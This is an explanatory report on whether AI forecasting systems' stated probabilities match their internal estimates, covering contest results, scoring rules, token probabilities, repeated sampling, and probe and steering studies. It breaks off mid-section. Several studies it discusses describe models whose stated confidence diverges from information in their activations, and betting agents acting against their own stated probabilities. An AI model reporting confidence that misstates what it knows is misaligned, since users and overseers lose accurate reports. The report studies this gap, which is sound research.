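# Whether AI forecasting systems' reported confidence matches their internal estimates

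## What does an AI forecaster report, and what would it mean for the report to match its estimate?

An AI forecaster is a computer system that answers questions about future events with probabilities. Most are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers add web search tools and a fixed procedure that turns the model's output into one number. Public contests now score these systems alongside human forecasters, and some of the systems place near the top.

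An AI forecaster reports a probability, such as "70%", which users will usually take for the system's own estimate. Other things could also count as its estimate: the model's internal activations while it processes the question, the varying answers it gives when someone repeats the question, and, in some deployments, the bets or decisions it makes. Each of these carries information about a probability, and any of them could differ from the reported number.

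*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, places forecasting systems on a continuum from simple to elaborate. At the simple end, a model reads a question and outputs a number in a single step. At the elaborate end, an agent, meaning a model that chooses and carries out actions in sequence, searches the open web and gathers evidence as it goes.

### From a question to a published number

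The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster is one of the more elaborate research systems, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes it in enough detail to follow a question through it. The question, from a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, was whether the reference website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January.

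The system runs in a loop of at most ten steps. At each step the model reads the record so far and writes its next action, which may be a web search, a page to open or the submission of a final answer. In the same output it updates a "belief state", a short structured note with a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence on either side, and the questions still open. In one run on the WorldAtlas question, the model first wrote a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.05, giving the reason that renaming attempts usually fail. It raised the probability to 0.65 after it found the executive order and the new label on Google Maps, and kept it there through several inconclusive searches. At the last step it submitted 0.28, saying that static websites take one to three years to update their maps.

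Four more runs on the same question followed other search paths. The five forecasts had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so the run that ended at 0.28 was closer to the truth than the average. Murphy averages anyway because the squared error of a mean forecast can never exceed the mean of the individual squared errors. The best run will sometimes be more accurate than the average, but nobody knows in advance which run that is.

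Many developers then apply a statistical correction, a curve they fit to past forecasts and outcomes to move new forecasts towards or away from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur et al., 2025) describes a system with all of these stages. Several agents search and forecast independently, a supervisor agent looks for points on which they disagree and may run further searches, and a correction produces the final answer. There are also smaller adjustments. For example, Murphy's submission tool limits every probability to between 0.02 and 0.98, and a run that fails outright counts as 0.50. The user may therefore receive a number that the model never wrote in any run.

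The middle step, from evidence to probability, is the hardest to inspect. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) illustrates the usual pattern with a forecast by GPT-5.4. The agent retrieves evidence, weighs it in prose, and assigns a probability without an explicit derivation. Murphy tried an explicit derivation, in which a model rated how typical each batch of search results would look if the event were going to happen and how typical if it were not, and the system combined the ratings by Bayes' rule. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, an accuracy scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The ordinary method, in which the model writes its next probability directly, scored 70.4. Murphy had tuned the explicit version on the same 80 questions, which if anything helped it. For now, developers who want an auditable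 derivation may have to accept less accurate forecasts.

### Inside the system and inside the network

The word "internal" has two meanings here. It can refer to text that the model writes but that doesn't appear in the published forecast, such as the 0.65 in the WorldAtlas run. That text is still as much a report as the final answer. "Internal" can also refer to the model's activations, which are the numbers that the layers of the neural network compute as they process the text.

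The written probability dropped from 0.65 to 0.28 at a step where no new search result arrived. On Murphy's reading, the final stretch of reasoning combined two existing concerns about the site's use of static map images. Alternatively, the activations may have leaned towards "no" for several steps while the written probability stayed the same. The trace does not show which account is correct. Researchers would need another kind of measurement, such as a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) or the probabilities that the model assigns to its next piece of text. Murphy does not claim that the written belief reveals the network's state. In his words, "the LLM does whatever it does", and the update involves no explicit likelihood or formal posterior.

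The written belief state also affects how much forecasts vary when the same question is repeated. When Murphy added the belief state to a system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical spread between runs on prediction-market questions fell from 0.094 to 0.030, and accuracy rose. With GPT-5.4, the spread rose slightly and accuracy showed no clear change. Adding the belief state did not change the underlying model. An estimate that researchers infer from agreement between runs therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, and a developer can change that estimate by changing only the scaffold.

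In some cases the network's estimate hardly affects the reported forecast. For questions about series in the DBnomics database, Murphy's system requires the model to call a statistical tool and submit the tool's figure. The forecast may be good, but if it matched anything in the network's activations, that would be either a coincidence or because the model had read the tool's output.

### How accurate the systems are now

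In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting research. ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, combines questions that a program generates from data series with questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

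The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its critics then made this their main objection. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objected that the AI systems were being compared with forecasts from a single point in time, made by people who had worked largely alone and updated little. It also cited the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

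That second objection affects what a stated probability means, because a model may report a number it has just read. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices available to them. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Without the price, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely above constant answers of 50%. With the price in the prompt, they scored 68.1, while copying it unchanged would have scored 70.9. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, and that the human forecasters had the price too. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat a good score on market questions as evidence of an independent estimate.

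Live contests compare AIs with people forecasting at the same time, rather than with a frozen human baseline. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place. One developer in Texas built the winner and says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months.

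Metaculus also runs FutureEval, in which hand-picked professionals answer a subset of the bots' questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The two-sided p-value for the summer lead was 0.935, which is too high to show a difference between the teams but doesn't establish that they are equal. In the spring season, the professionals led by 1.25 points, and Metaculus gave a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score relative to theirs. Individual professionals still held the top four places in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the near-tie applies only to the team of the ten best bots.

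People close to the field read these results similarly. In 2025, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, judged that language models could not compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close, though he likens the tournaments to exhibition matches. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the contest a statistical dead heat. A later post on the blog put AI level with or ahead of top humans on traditional questions but left open how it does on conditional questions (what happens to one event if another occurs) and long-range ones.

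### Scoring a stated probability

All of these results score the published number against what happened. Researchers use several scoring methods, which reward different things. The table shows three invented forecasters who answer the same ten questions. Four of the first five events happened, and one of the last five did.

| Forecaster | Stated probability, questions 1–5 | Stated probability, questions 6–10 | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
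|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 80% of the events it puts at 80% happen. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a forecaster is from this. To compute it, one groups forecasts with similar probabilities, finds the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. B is perfectly calibrated because four in five of its 0.80 events and one in five of its 0.20 events happened. A is too, because it put every event at 0.50 and half of them happened. C is off by 0.15 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.15. Murphy's system had an ECE of 0.083 on the 80 questions of the Bayes experiment.

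A has a perfect ECE even though it never distinguished one question from another, which shows the weakness of the measure. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a forecaster separates events that happened from events that did not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event of the first kind had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen event of the second, with ties counting half. A scores 0.50, the same as guessing at random. B and C both score 0.80, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts and C ranks the questions exactly as B does.

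The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Brier Index converts the score to a scale that is easier to read, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose that the belief is p and the report is q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it does not and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

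p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q = p. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.70 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.70 and 0.25 if it reports 0.90. A report that is off by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty. The result also assumes that the forecaster has a single belief p. For a system that writes 0.65, submits 0.28 and publishes 0.57, it is unclear which of the three would be p.

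### Calibration, faithfulness and coherence

Calibration is how well the stated probability matches outcomes, faithfulness is how well it matches an internal estimate, and coherence is how well it matches the system's own choices. A forecaster can do well on any one of these and badly on another. The forecasters in the table are examples of this, if we make some assumptions about what goes on inside them.

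Suppose a reliable probe read 0.80 from A's activations on each of the first five questions and 0.20 on each of the rest. A's reports would still be perfectly calibrated, but each would differ from the internal estimate by 0.30. This gap does affect A's Brier score, which is 0.25, whereas its internal estimates would have scored 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is the square of 0.30, as the derivation predicts. Now suppose the probe read 0.95 and 0.05 from C's activations. C's reports would match its internal estimates but still be overconfident. A statistical correction that moved the reports to 0.80 and 0.20 would make them calibrated, but each would then differ from the internal estimate by 0.15. Developers who correct forecasts this way are usually right to do so, since users want accurate numbers, but the corrected numbers are less informative about the network.

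Most work on faithfulness so far concerns factual answers in ordinary prose, where the "report" is the wording. *MetaFaith* (2025) defines the score of a response as

1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|,

taken over its N assertions. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give an assertion on the strength of its phrasing alone, so that "possibly born in 1961" ranks below "born in 1961". Intrinsic confidence comes from repeated sampling: the more often fresh answers contradict the assertion, the lower it is. A model that is nearly always sure could earn a high average just by always sounding sure, so researchers also average the score evenly across levels of confidence. On that version, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. That is a low result, because *Can LLMs Use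 Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives 0.5 as the score for wording that has no relation to confidence at all. A numerical forecast removes one source of error, since nobody has to guess what probability a phrase conveys. Whether it brings the report any closer to the internal estimate is a separate matter, which scores for hedged prose cannot settle.

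Coherence can fail even when the other two hold. For example, B's 0.80 could match both its activations and the frequencies, but B could still pay 90 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens. The contract is worth only 80 cents at B's stated probability. Stair AI (2026), which sells auditing tools for AI agents, reported roughly this behaviour in a press release about 56 agents that bet on World Cup matches. In 24% of bets, the agents acted against the outcome their own reasoning most supported, and 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to fit their stated probabilities.

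The 24% figure may overstate incoherence, because an agent can coherently bet against the outcome it thinks likelier. If an agent gives a team a 60% chance of winning, and the market charges 75 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the team wins, the agent should bet against the team. The opposite contract costs about 25 cents and is worth 40 cents by the agent's own estimate. The figure for bet sizes is better evidence of incoherence, although one tournament's profits depend heavily on luck and the company has a product to sell.

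### The chance of the event and the chance of being right

Event probability is the chance that something happens, and answer confidence is the chance that the model's answer is correct. If a model gives an event a 3% chance and answers "no", the event probability is 0.03 and the answer confidence is 0.97. When asked who will win an election, a model might name a candidate and add "60%". That number is its confidence in the answer and doesn't specify the other candidates' chances.

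The choice between them changes the scores. If we treat B's forecasts as answers, "yes" to the first five questions and "no" to the last five, then eight of the ten answers are right and each has confidence 0.80. Calibration is still perfect. But the AUROC, now the chance that a correct answer has more confidence than a wrong one, falls from 0.80 to 0.50 because all ten confidences are equal. B's forecasts help distinguish events that happen from events that don't, but its confidence gives no indication of which answers are right.

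Murphy's belief state also includes a confidence level of low, medium or high, which indicates how firm the probability estimate is. For example, a forecaster can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

A model's reported probability and a probe's output can agree even when the numbers differ, because one may refer to the event and the other to the model's answer. Suppose a model gives an event a 10% chance and answers "no" when asked whether it will happen. A probe that researchers trained to separate right answers from wrong ones gives that answer 0.90. The two numbers agree exactly, since a 90% chance that "no" is right is the same as a 10% chance that the event happens. Comparing them directly would show a false gap of 0.80.

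## How can an internal estimate be measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers have three main ways to look for an internal estimate. They can read the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or train a probe on its activations. A later section covers estimates inferred from a system's bets and decisions. Each method yields a number that researchers interpret as the model's estimate, but the number may reflect something else. Most experiments so far use trivia and exam questions, where the number is the model's confidence in its answer, so their results may not hold for forecasts of events.

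### Token probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes each token, its last layer gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If a prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", a researcher can read the probability of each in a single run. Many commercial services do not provide these probabilities, but a researcher can approximate them by sampling the answer many times.

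When an answer has several tokens, the researcher has to choose how to combine their probabilities. Multiplying them penalises long answers, so four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66. Their geometric mean is 0.9, and it doesn't fall merely because an answer is longer. The researcher can also show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, with the rest on other tokens, the result is 0.75.

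Asking a model about proposed answers also makes it possible to check whether its confidences are consistent. If only one of several rival answers can be right, the model's confidences in them should add up to at most 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes such a test on trivia questions with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. For some of the questions the model got wrong, the total was near zero, as one would hope. But for others it was very high, and the mean and median totals were higher for the questions the model got wrong than for those it got right. This suggests that the model sometimes accepts several incompatible answers when it doesn't know the right one.

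### Why a token probability is not an event probability

A token probability is the chance that the model writes something, which can differ from the chance that the thing is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues this with the example of a biased coin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and that a model describing a toss puts 0.40 on "Heads", 0.30 on "The coin landed on heads" and 0.30 on "Tails". A researcher who looks up "Heads" finds only 0.40, because the two wordings of heads split the event's probability. Comparing only "Heads" with "Tails" gives 0.57. Adding up every wording that means heads gives the correct 0.70, but the researcher has to decide which wordings to include, and it isn't obvious how to count a reply like "probably heads".

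Restricting the model to "Yes" and "No" removes most of the wording problem, but predicting an outcome is still a different task from estimating its probability. If a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, a model predicting the flips does best by always answering "heads", which is right 70% of the time. Answering "heads" on 70% of flips and "tails" on the rest would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Because developers train models to give correct answers, a well-trained model should put nearly all its token probability on "heads", even if its internal estimate is 0.70.

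If nobody asks for a prediction, the model continues the text roughly as people would write it, and people don't report events in proportion to how often they happen. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

Critics of using token probabilities as estimates of events recommend asking the model for the probability outright, since a model that aims at accuracy does best by reporting 70% when that is its estimate. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but think further training can address this weakness in current models. Their opponents consider token probabilities usable estimates of events, and multiple-choice token probabilities are sometimes well calibrated. Still, if a model states 70% and gives "Yes" a token probability of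 0.98, the gap is not by itself evidence that it is misreporting a belief, because a model can be almost certain to answer "Yes" about an event it estimates at 70%. Faithfulness scores, such as the one in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, have the same limitation whenever they derive "intrinsic confidence" from how readily the model produces an answer.

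Token probabilities can still be informative. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the model's stated confidence. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, so these figures don't show whether either measure is calibrated.

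### Repeated answers

Anyone who can query a model can ask it the same question ten times and count how often each answer appears. The main drawback is the extra runs. If the answers are free text, the researcher also needs a way to tell which ones mean the same thing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, sampled five responses to each question and used a second model to group those with the same meaning. They computed semantic entropy, which is higher when the responses spread over more groups.

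Agreement between runs may reflect a fixed tendency to answer one way rather than certainty. If a model always answers "heads" when asked to predict a coin toss, a researcher who took this agreement as its internal estimate would conclude that it is certain. Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

If each run of a forecasting system gives a "yes" or a "no", the share of "yes" answers could at least serve as an estimate of the event's probability. If each run gives a probability, the spread of those numbers measures how stable the forecast is. Five runs that all give 0.50 have no spread, yet 0.50 is the most uncertain forecast possible. The spread of Murphy's WorldAtlas forecasts likewise measures stability rather than uncertainty about the event.

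*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Gemma 3 4B and used the number that matched the answer key as the score. It reports an AUROC of 0.999, but the score already contained the truth about each question. In a separate set of 2,000 questions, the model answered 48% correctly in all ten samples and 36% correctly in none, so the outcome of any single attempt was easy to predict from the others. No answer key exists for an event that hasn't happened yet, and consistency alone can't distinguish a forecaster that is wrong ten times in a row from one that is right each time.

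### Probes on activations

A probe is typically a weighted sum of a model's activations, with the weights chosen so that the sum predicts something the researcher already knows. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, ran each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then used regression to fit a probe that predicted this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the observed share.

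Fitting a probe requires questions with known answers and access to the model's activations, so outside researchers are mostly limited to models with public weights. Results also depend on the layer probed. Cacioli's probes on Gemma 3 4B had AUROCs from 0.619 in the first layer to 0.837 in a middle one. On the same questions, the AUROC was only 0.554 for the model's stated confidence and 0.701 for the entropy of its first token's probabilities. The stated confidence was unlikely to score higher, because the model reported near-maximum confidence on 98% of questions.

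The main objection to probes is that they may not measure the model's own estimate. A probe trained on outcomes learns to use anything in the activations that correlates with being right. Suppose a model is usually right about geography and usually wrong about cricket. Its activations must represent the topic for it to answer at all, so a probe could predict its accuracy from the topic alone, even if the model never estimates its own accuracy. The probe's output would then be the researcher's estimate, computed from the model's activations using labels that show which past answers were correct.

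Kumaran and colleagues found direct evidence that a model's activations can contain information that does not affect its output. Their probes could read both correctness and stated confidence at positions in the text where altering the activations did not change the stated confidence. A high probe score at such a position therefore does not show what the model does with the information.

### What would show that a model uses the estimate

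To show that a model uses an internal estimate, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Kumaran and colleagues ran a series of such experiments. Their prompt contained a question and the model's answer, then asked for a confidence rating. They focused on the activations at the line break right after the answer and at the colon right before the rating.

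The first experiment computed the direction in which activations differ between confident and unconfident cases, and added it to the activations at one position. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, depending on the sign, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Adding it one token after the line break had no effect.

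The researchers replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which lowered the stated confidence to the lowest category. Putting back the original activations at the line break alone partly restored the stated confidence. They also took the line-break activations from a question the model answered with low confidence and inserted them into one it answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell even though the question and answer were unchanged, so the line break is unlikely to store only the content of the answer.

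The results suggest that the model forms something like a confidence estimate as it finishes answering and retrieves it when asked for a rating. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns with other prompts, other datasets and two other models. They disclose that they work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. Their main experiments suppressed written reasoning, which most AI forecasters rely on, though one of the additional models did reason before answering.

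These experiments show that the activations at the line break affect the stated confidence, but those activations could still be a poor guide to the truth. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces stated confidence to a circuit, a set of connected components inside the network, and concludes that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to but is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. Its experiments included a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which may partly explain the poorer result. There would be stronger evidence that a model treats a number as its estimate if the same intervention also changed other behaviour, such as whether the model declines to answer, keeps searching or places a bet.

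### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

To compare a model's internal information about its accuracy with the information behind its stated confidence, Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would be right and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the probes explained 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and 85% in its stated confidence. But the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information needed to state its confidence accurately but does not use it when it writes the number.

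The angle between the probes is weaker evidence than it seems. The probes came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating. Activations also have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Even probes with perpendicular weights can make related predictions, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. When Miao and Ungar used a single prompt and compared the average activations of high and low cases instead, the cosine similarity rose to 0.26 in one layer, which indicates partial alignment.

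When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity between the two directions fell as low as −0.63, meaning they were largely opposed. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". But the prompt in their appendix asks the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and they generally took activations at the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning at that point, so it is unclear how much reasoning contributed to the effect. AI forecasters usually reason first and give the number last.

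Miao and Ungar's steering experiments are more convincing about the stated number itself. Adding the stated-confidence direction raised Mistral-7B's average confidence on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. They then adjusted the steering strength for each question so that the stated number would match the accuracy probe. Expected calibration error on maths fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B. This shows that the probe was well calibrated and that steering can make the stated number follow it, but not that the model had been treating the probe's number as its own estimate, because the same procedure could make it state almost any number. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether the result holds for larger ones.

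### How closely stated and internal confidence agree

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, they asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, then compared that confidence with the token probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135. Two quantities with that correlation share less than 2% of their variance.

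Averaging makes the two measures seem to agree more than they do. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each measure for every combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.48. Much of that correlation arose because instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, tended to have higher values on both measures than base models, which have only learned to continue text. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between averages was practically zero.

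Instruction tuning also made stated confidence less accurate, with an average ECE of 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models. The gap between stated and token-based confidence was somewhat larger too (0.271 against 0.241). The question-level correlation between the two measures was slightly higher in instruction-tuned models (0.172 against 0.118), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many instruction-tuned models had token probabilities near 1 and stated confidences near the top of the scale, and a correlation is hard to detect when both measures vary so little. Wagner and Abend's argument implies high token probabilities, since a model trained to give the best answer should concentrate probability on it.

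Difficulty affects the size of the gap. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) audited small open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, the five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token-based confidence on the same questions. On four easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated. Stated confidence was worst calibrated where the models scored lowest, which is discouraging for forecasting, although models this small are a poor guide to the systems that win contests.

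The audit also found that measured calibration can depend heavily on how an answer's probability is calculated. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the raw probability of the chosen letter or divide it by the total probability of all the valid letters. If "B" has 0.20 and the other letters have 0.05 together, the first method gives 0.20 and the second 0.80. Researchers report calibration errors from both methods under the same name. Switching between them changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, and in one case it fell from 0.891 to 0.066. Stated confidence could also be hard to measure. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B almost never gave a confidence that the software could read on three of the five tests.

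Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the effect of the measurement by holding everything else fixed. They collected answers and stated confidences from five open models on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations. They then computed the token probability of the same answers after different text, such as the bare question or the full prompt that had originally produced the answer, including its request for a confidence.

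| Measure, average of 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probabilities ranked answers worse than stated confidence did after the bare question, but better after the original prompt. The nearly equal ECEs are misleading, because the average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The models went from looking underconfident to looking overconfident, which improved calibration in some combinations and worsened it in others. The ECE gap between stated and token-based confidence changed by 0.287 on average, about as much as its average size (0.304). The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only clear reversals. The shift also appeared in models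 of up to 72 billion parameters.

Measuring an answer's probability after the original prompt seems more natural if the aim is to learn how confident the model was when it gave that answer. Measuring it after the bare question gives the probability of the answer in a situation where the model never produced it. Published studies differ on which text they use, and some don't report it. These differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement over whether models state their internal confidence faithfully.

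### Measurements on forecasting tasks

Only a few studies have applied these measures to predictions. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test called EvolveCast from 1,613 Metaculus questions, each paired with a related news item. Each model forecast once without the news and once with it. The researchers recorded the likelihood the model stated, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average token probability of its written answer. They then compared the change in each measure with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

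Neither measure tracked the human forecasters well. For the best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the stated likelihood moved in the same direction as the community's forecast in 35% of cases and the token-based measure did so in 34%, counting "no change" as a direction. The models usually moved too little. They did better when the prompt asked whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. An 8-billion-parameter model then matched the community in 49% of cases, compared with 34% when the researchers calculated the direction from the difference between its two stated likelihoods. The model apparently had some information about direction that its stated likelihoods did not reflect.

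The two measures had similar percentages but may still have disagreed with each other, because Yuan and colleagues compared each with the human forecasts, and two measures can be wrong on different questions. They also counted any change in the stated likelihood as a movement but ignored changes below 0.05 in the token-based measure. A more serious problem is that the average token probability describes how readily the model wrote its answer, whichever answer that was. It is a kind of confidence in the answer, and the published formula does not convert it into the probability of the event when the answer is "no".

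Probes can also target what a model is about to predict, which requires no answer key. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and had it continue the series 100 times, producing a distribution over the next value. They then trained probes to predict the median, quartiles and other points of that distribution from the activations at the end of the input, before the model had written any digits.

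On artificial series, the probes identified the order of magnitude of the model's prediction more than 90% of the time. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's samples contained between 90.5% and 91.3%. A probe's single estimate of the next value was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples and required much less computation. Performance dropped on datasets held out from training, where the 90% intervals contained 82% of the samples for probes trained on real series and 68% for probes trained only on artificial series.

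This is good evidence that the model's activations encode the spread of its upcoming predictions as well as a best guess. But the coverage figures compare the probe with the model's own samples, so they do not show that the model's uncertainty was realistic. Wagner and Abend's objection applies less here than to yes/no questions, because Llama-2-7B was continuing a series without being told to name the likeliest value, and its samples could plausibly reflect a range of outcomes. The experiment did not test whether the same holds when a model reads news and estimates the chance of an election result. The closest evidence for text-based forecasting comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), in which a probe on a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, with almost the same AUROC.

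## What did probes find inside forecasting models?

The most direct evidence on forecasting models comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a July 2026 study by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues. They trained probes on models that answer questions about future news, and compared the probes' output with the models' stated probabilities. They also changed the news articles in the prompt to see whether the written reasoning changed with the forecast, and made one model answer without reasoning first.

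The authors come from two companies with an interest in the result. Goodfire develops tools for studying what happens inside neural networks, and Eternis develops the forecasting models used in most of the experiments. Goodfire's AI research agent, Silico, ran the experiments largely on its own, with human feedback. The authors say they reviewed and edited all the designs, findings and figures. As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the study. Its discussion page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has only a promotional comment and an automated list of similar papers.

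### The OpenForesight questions

The questions come from OpenForesight, a public dataset that Chandak, Goel and colleagues built from news articles for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). The paper later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Curating the Future*. One language model reads an article and writes up to three questions whose short answers appear in it. A second model rejects questions that are ambiguous or that the article doesn't settle, and keeps the best one from each article. One question is who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

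The first model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 articles, and 52,183 remained after filtering. More than 40% of the questions selected partway through filtering contained their own answers. When Chandak and colleagues trained a forecaster on unfiltered questions, it got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for answers in the question text. Their test set has 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, from five news outlets that supplied no training questions. Along with each question, the forecaster usually receives five passages from news articles published at least a month before the question resolves.

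The model gives a short answer in its own words and a probability that the answer is right. In the probe study, the prompt explained how the model would be scored. A right answer with stated probability q scores −(1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −1 − q². This is the Brier penalty with an extra point deducted for a wrong answer, so the model still maximizes its expected score by stating c, the answer's real chance of being right. That expected score is c² − 1, which rises with c, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

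The stated number is therefore the model's confidence in its own answer, whereas most prediction-market questions name an event and ask for its probability. A probe that predicts whether a model will name the right person may not work as well on those questions, and the study doesn't test this.

### How the researchers built the probes

Most of the probe experiments use Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Eternis fine-tuned for forecasting. Each probe used activations from one of the model's 36 layers to predict whether the model's final answer would be right. For the probes' training data, the model answered each OpenForesight training question once, and another language model judged whether the answer matched the outcome.

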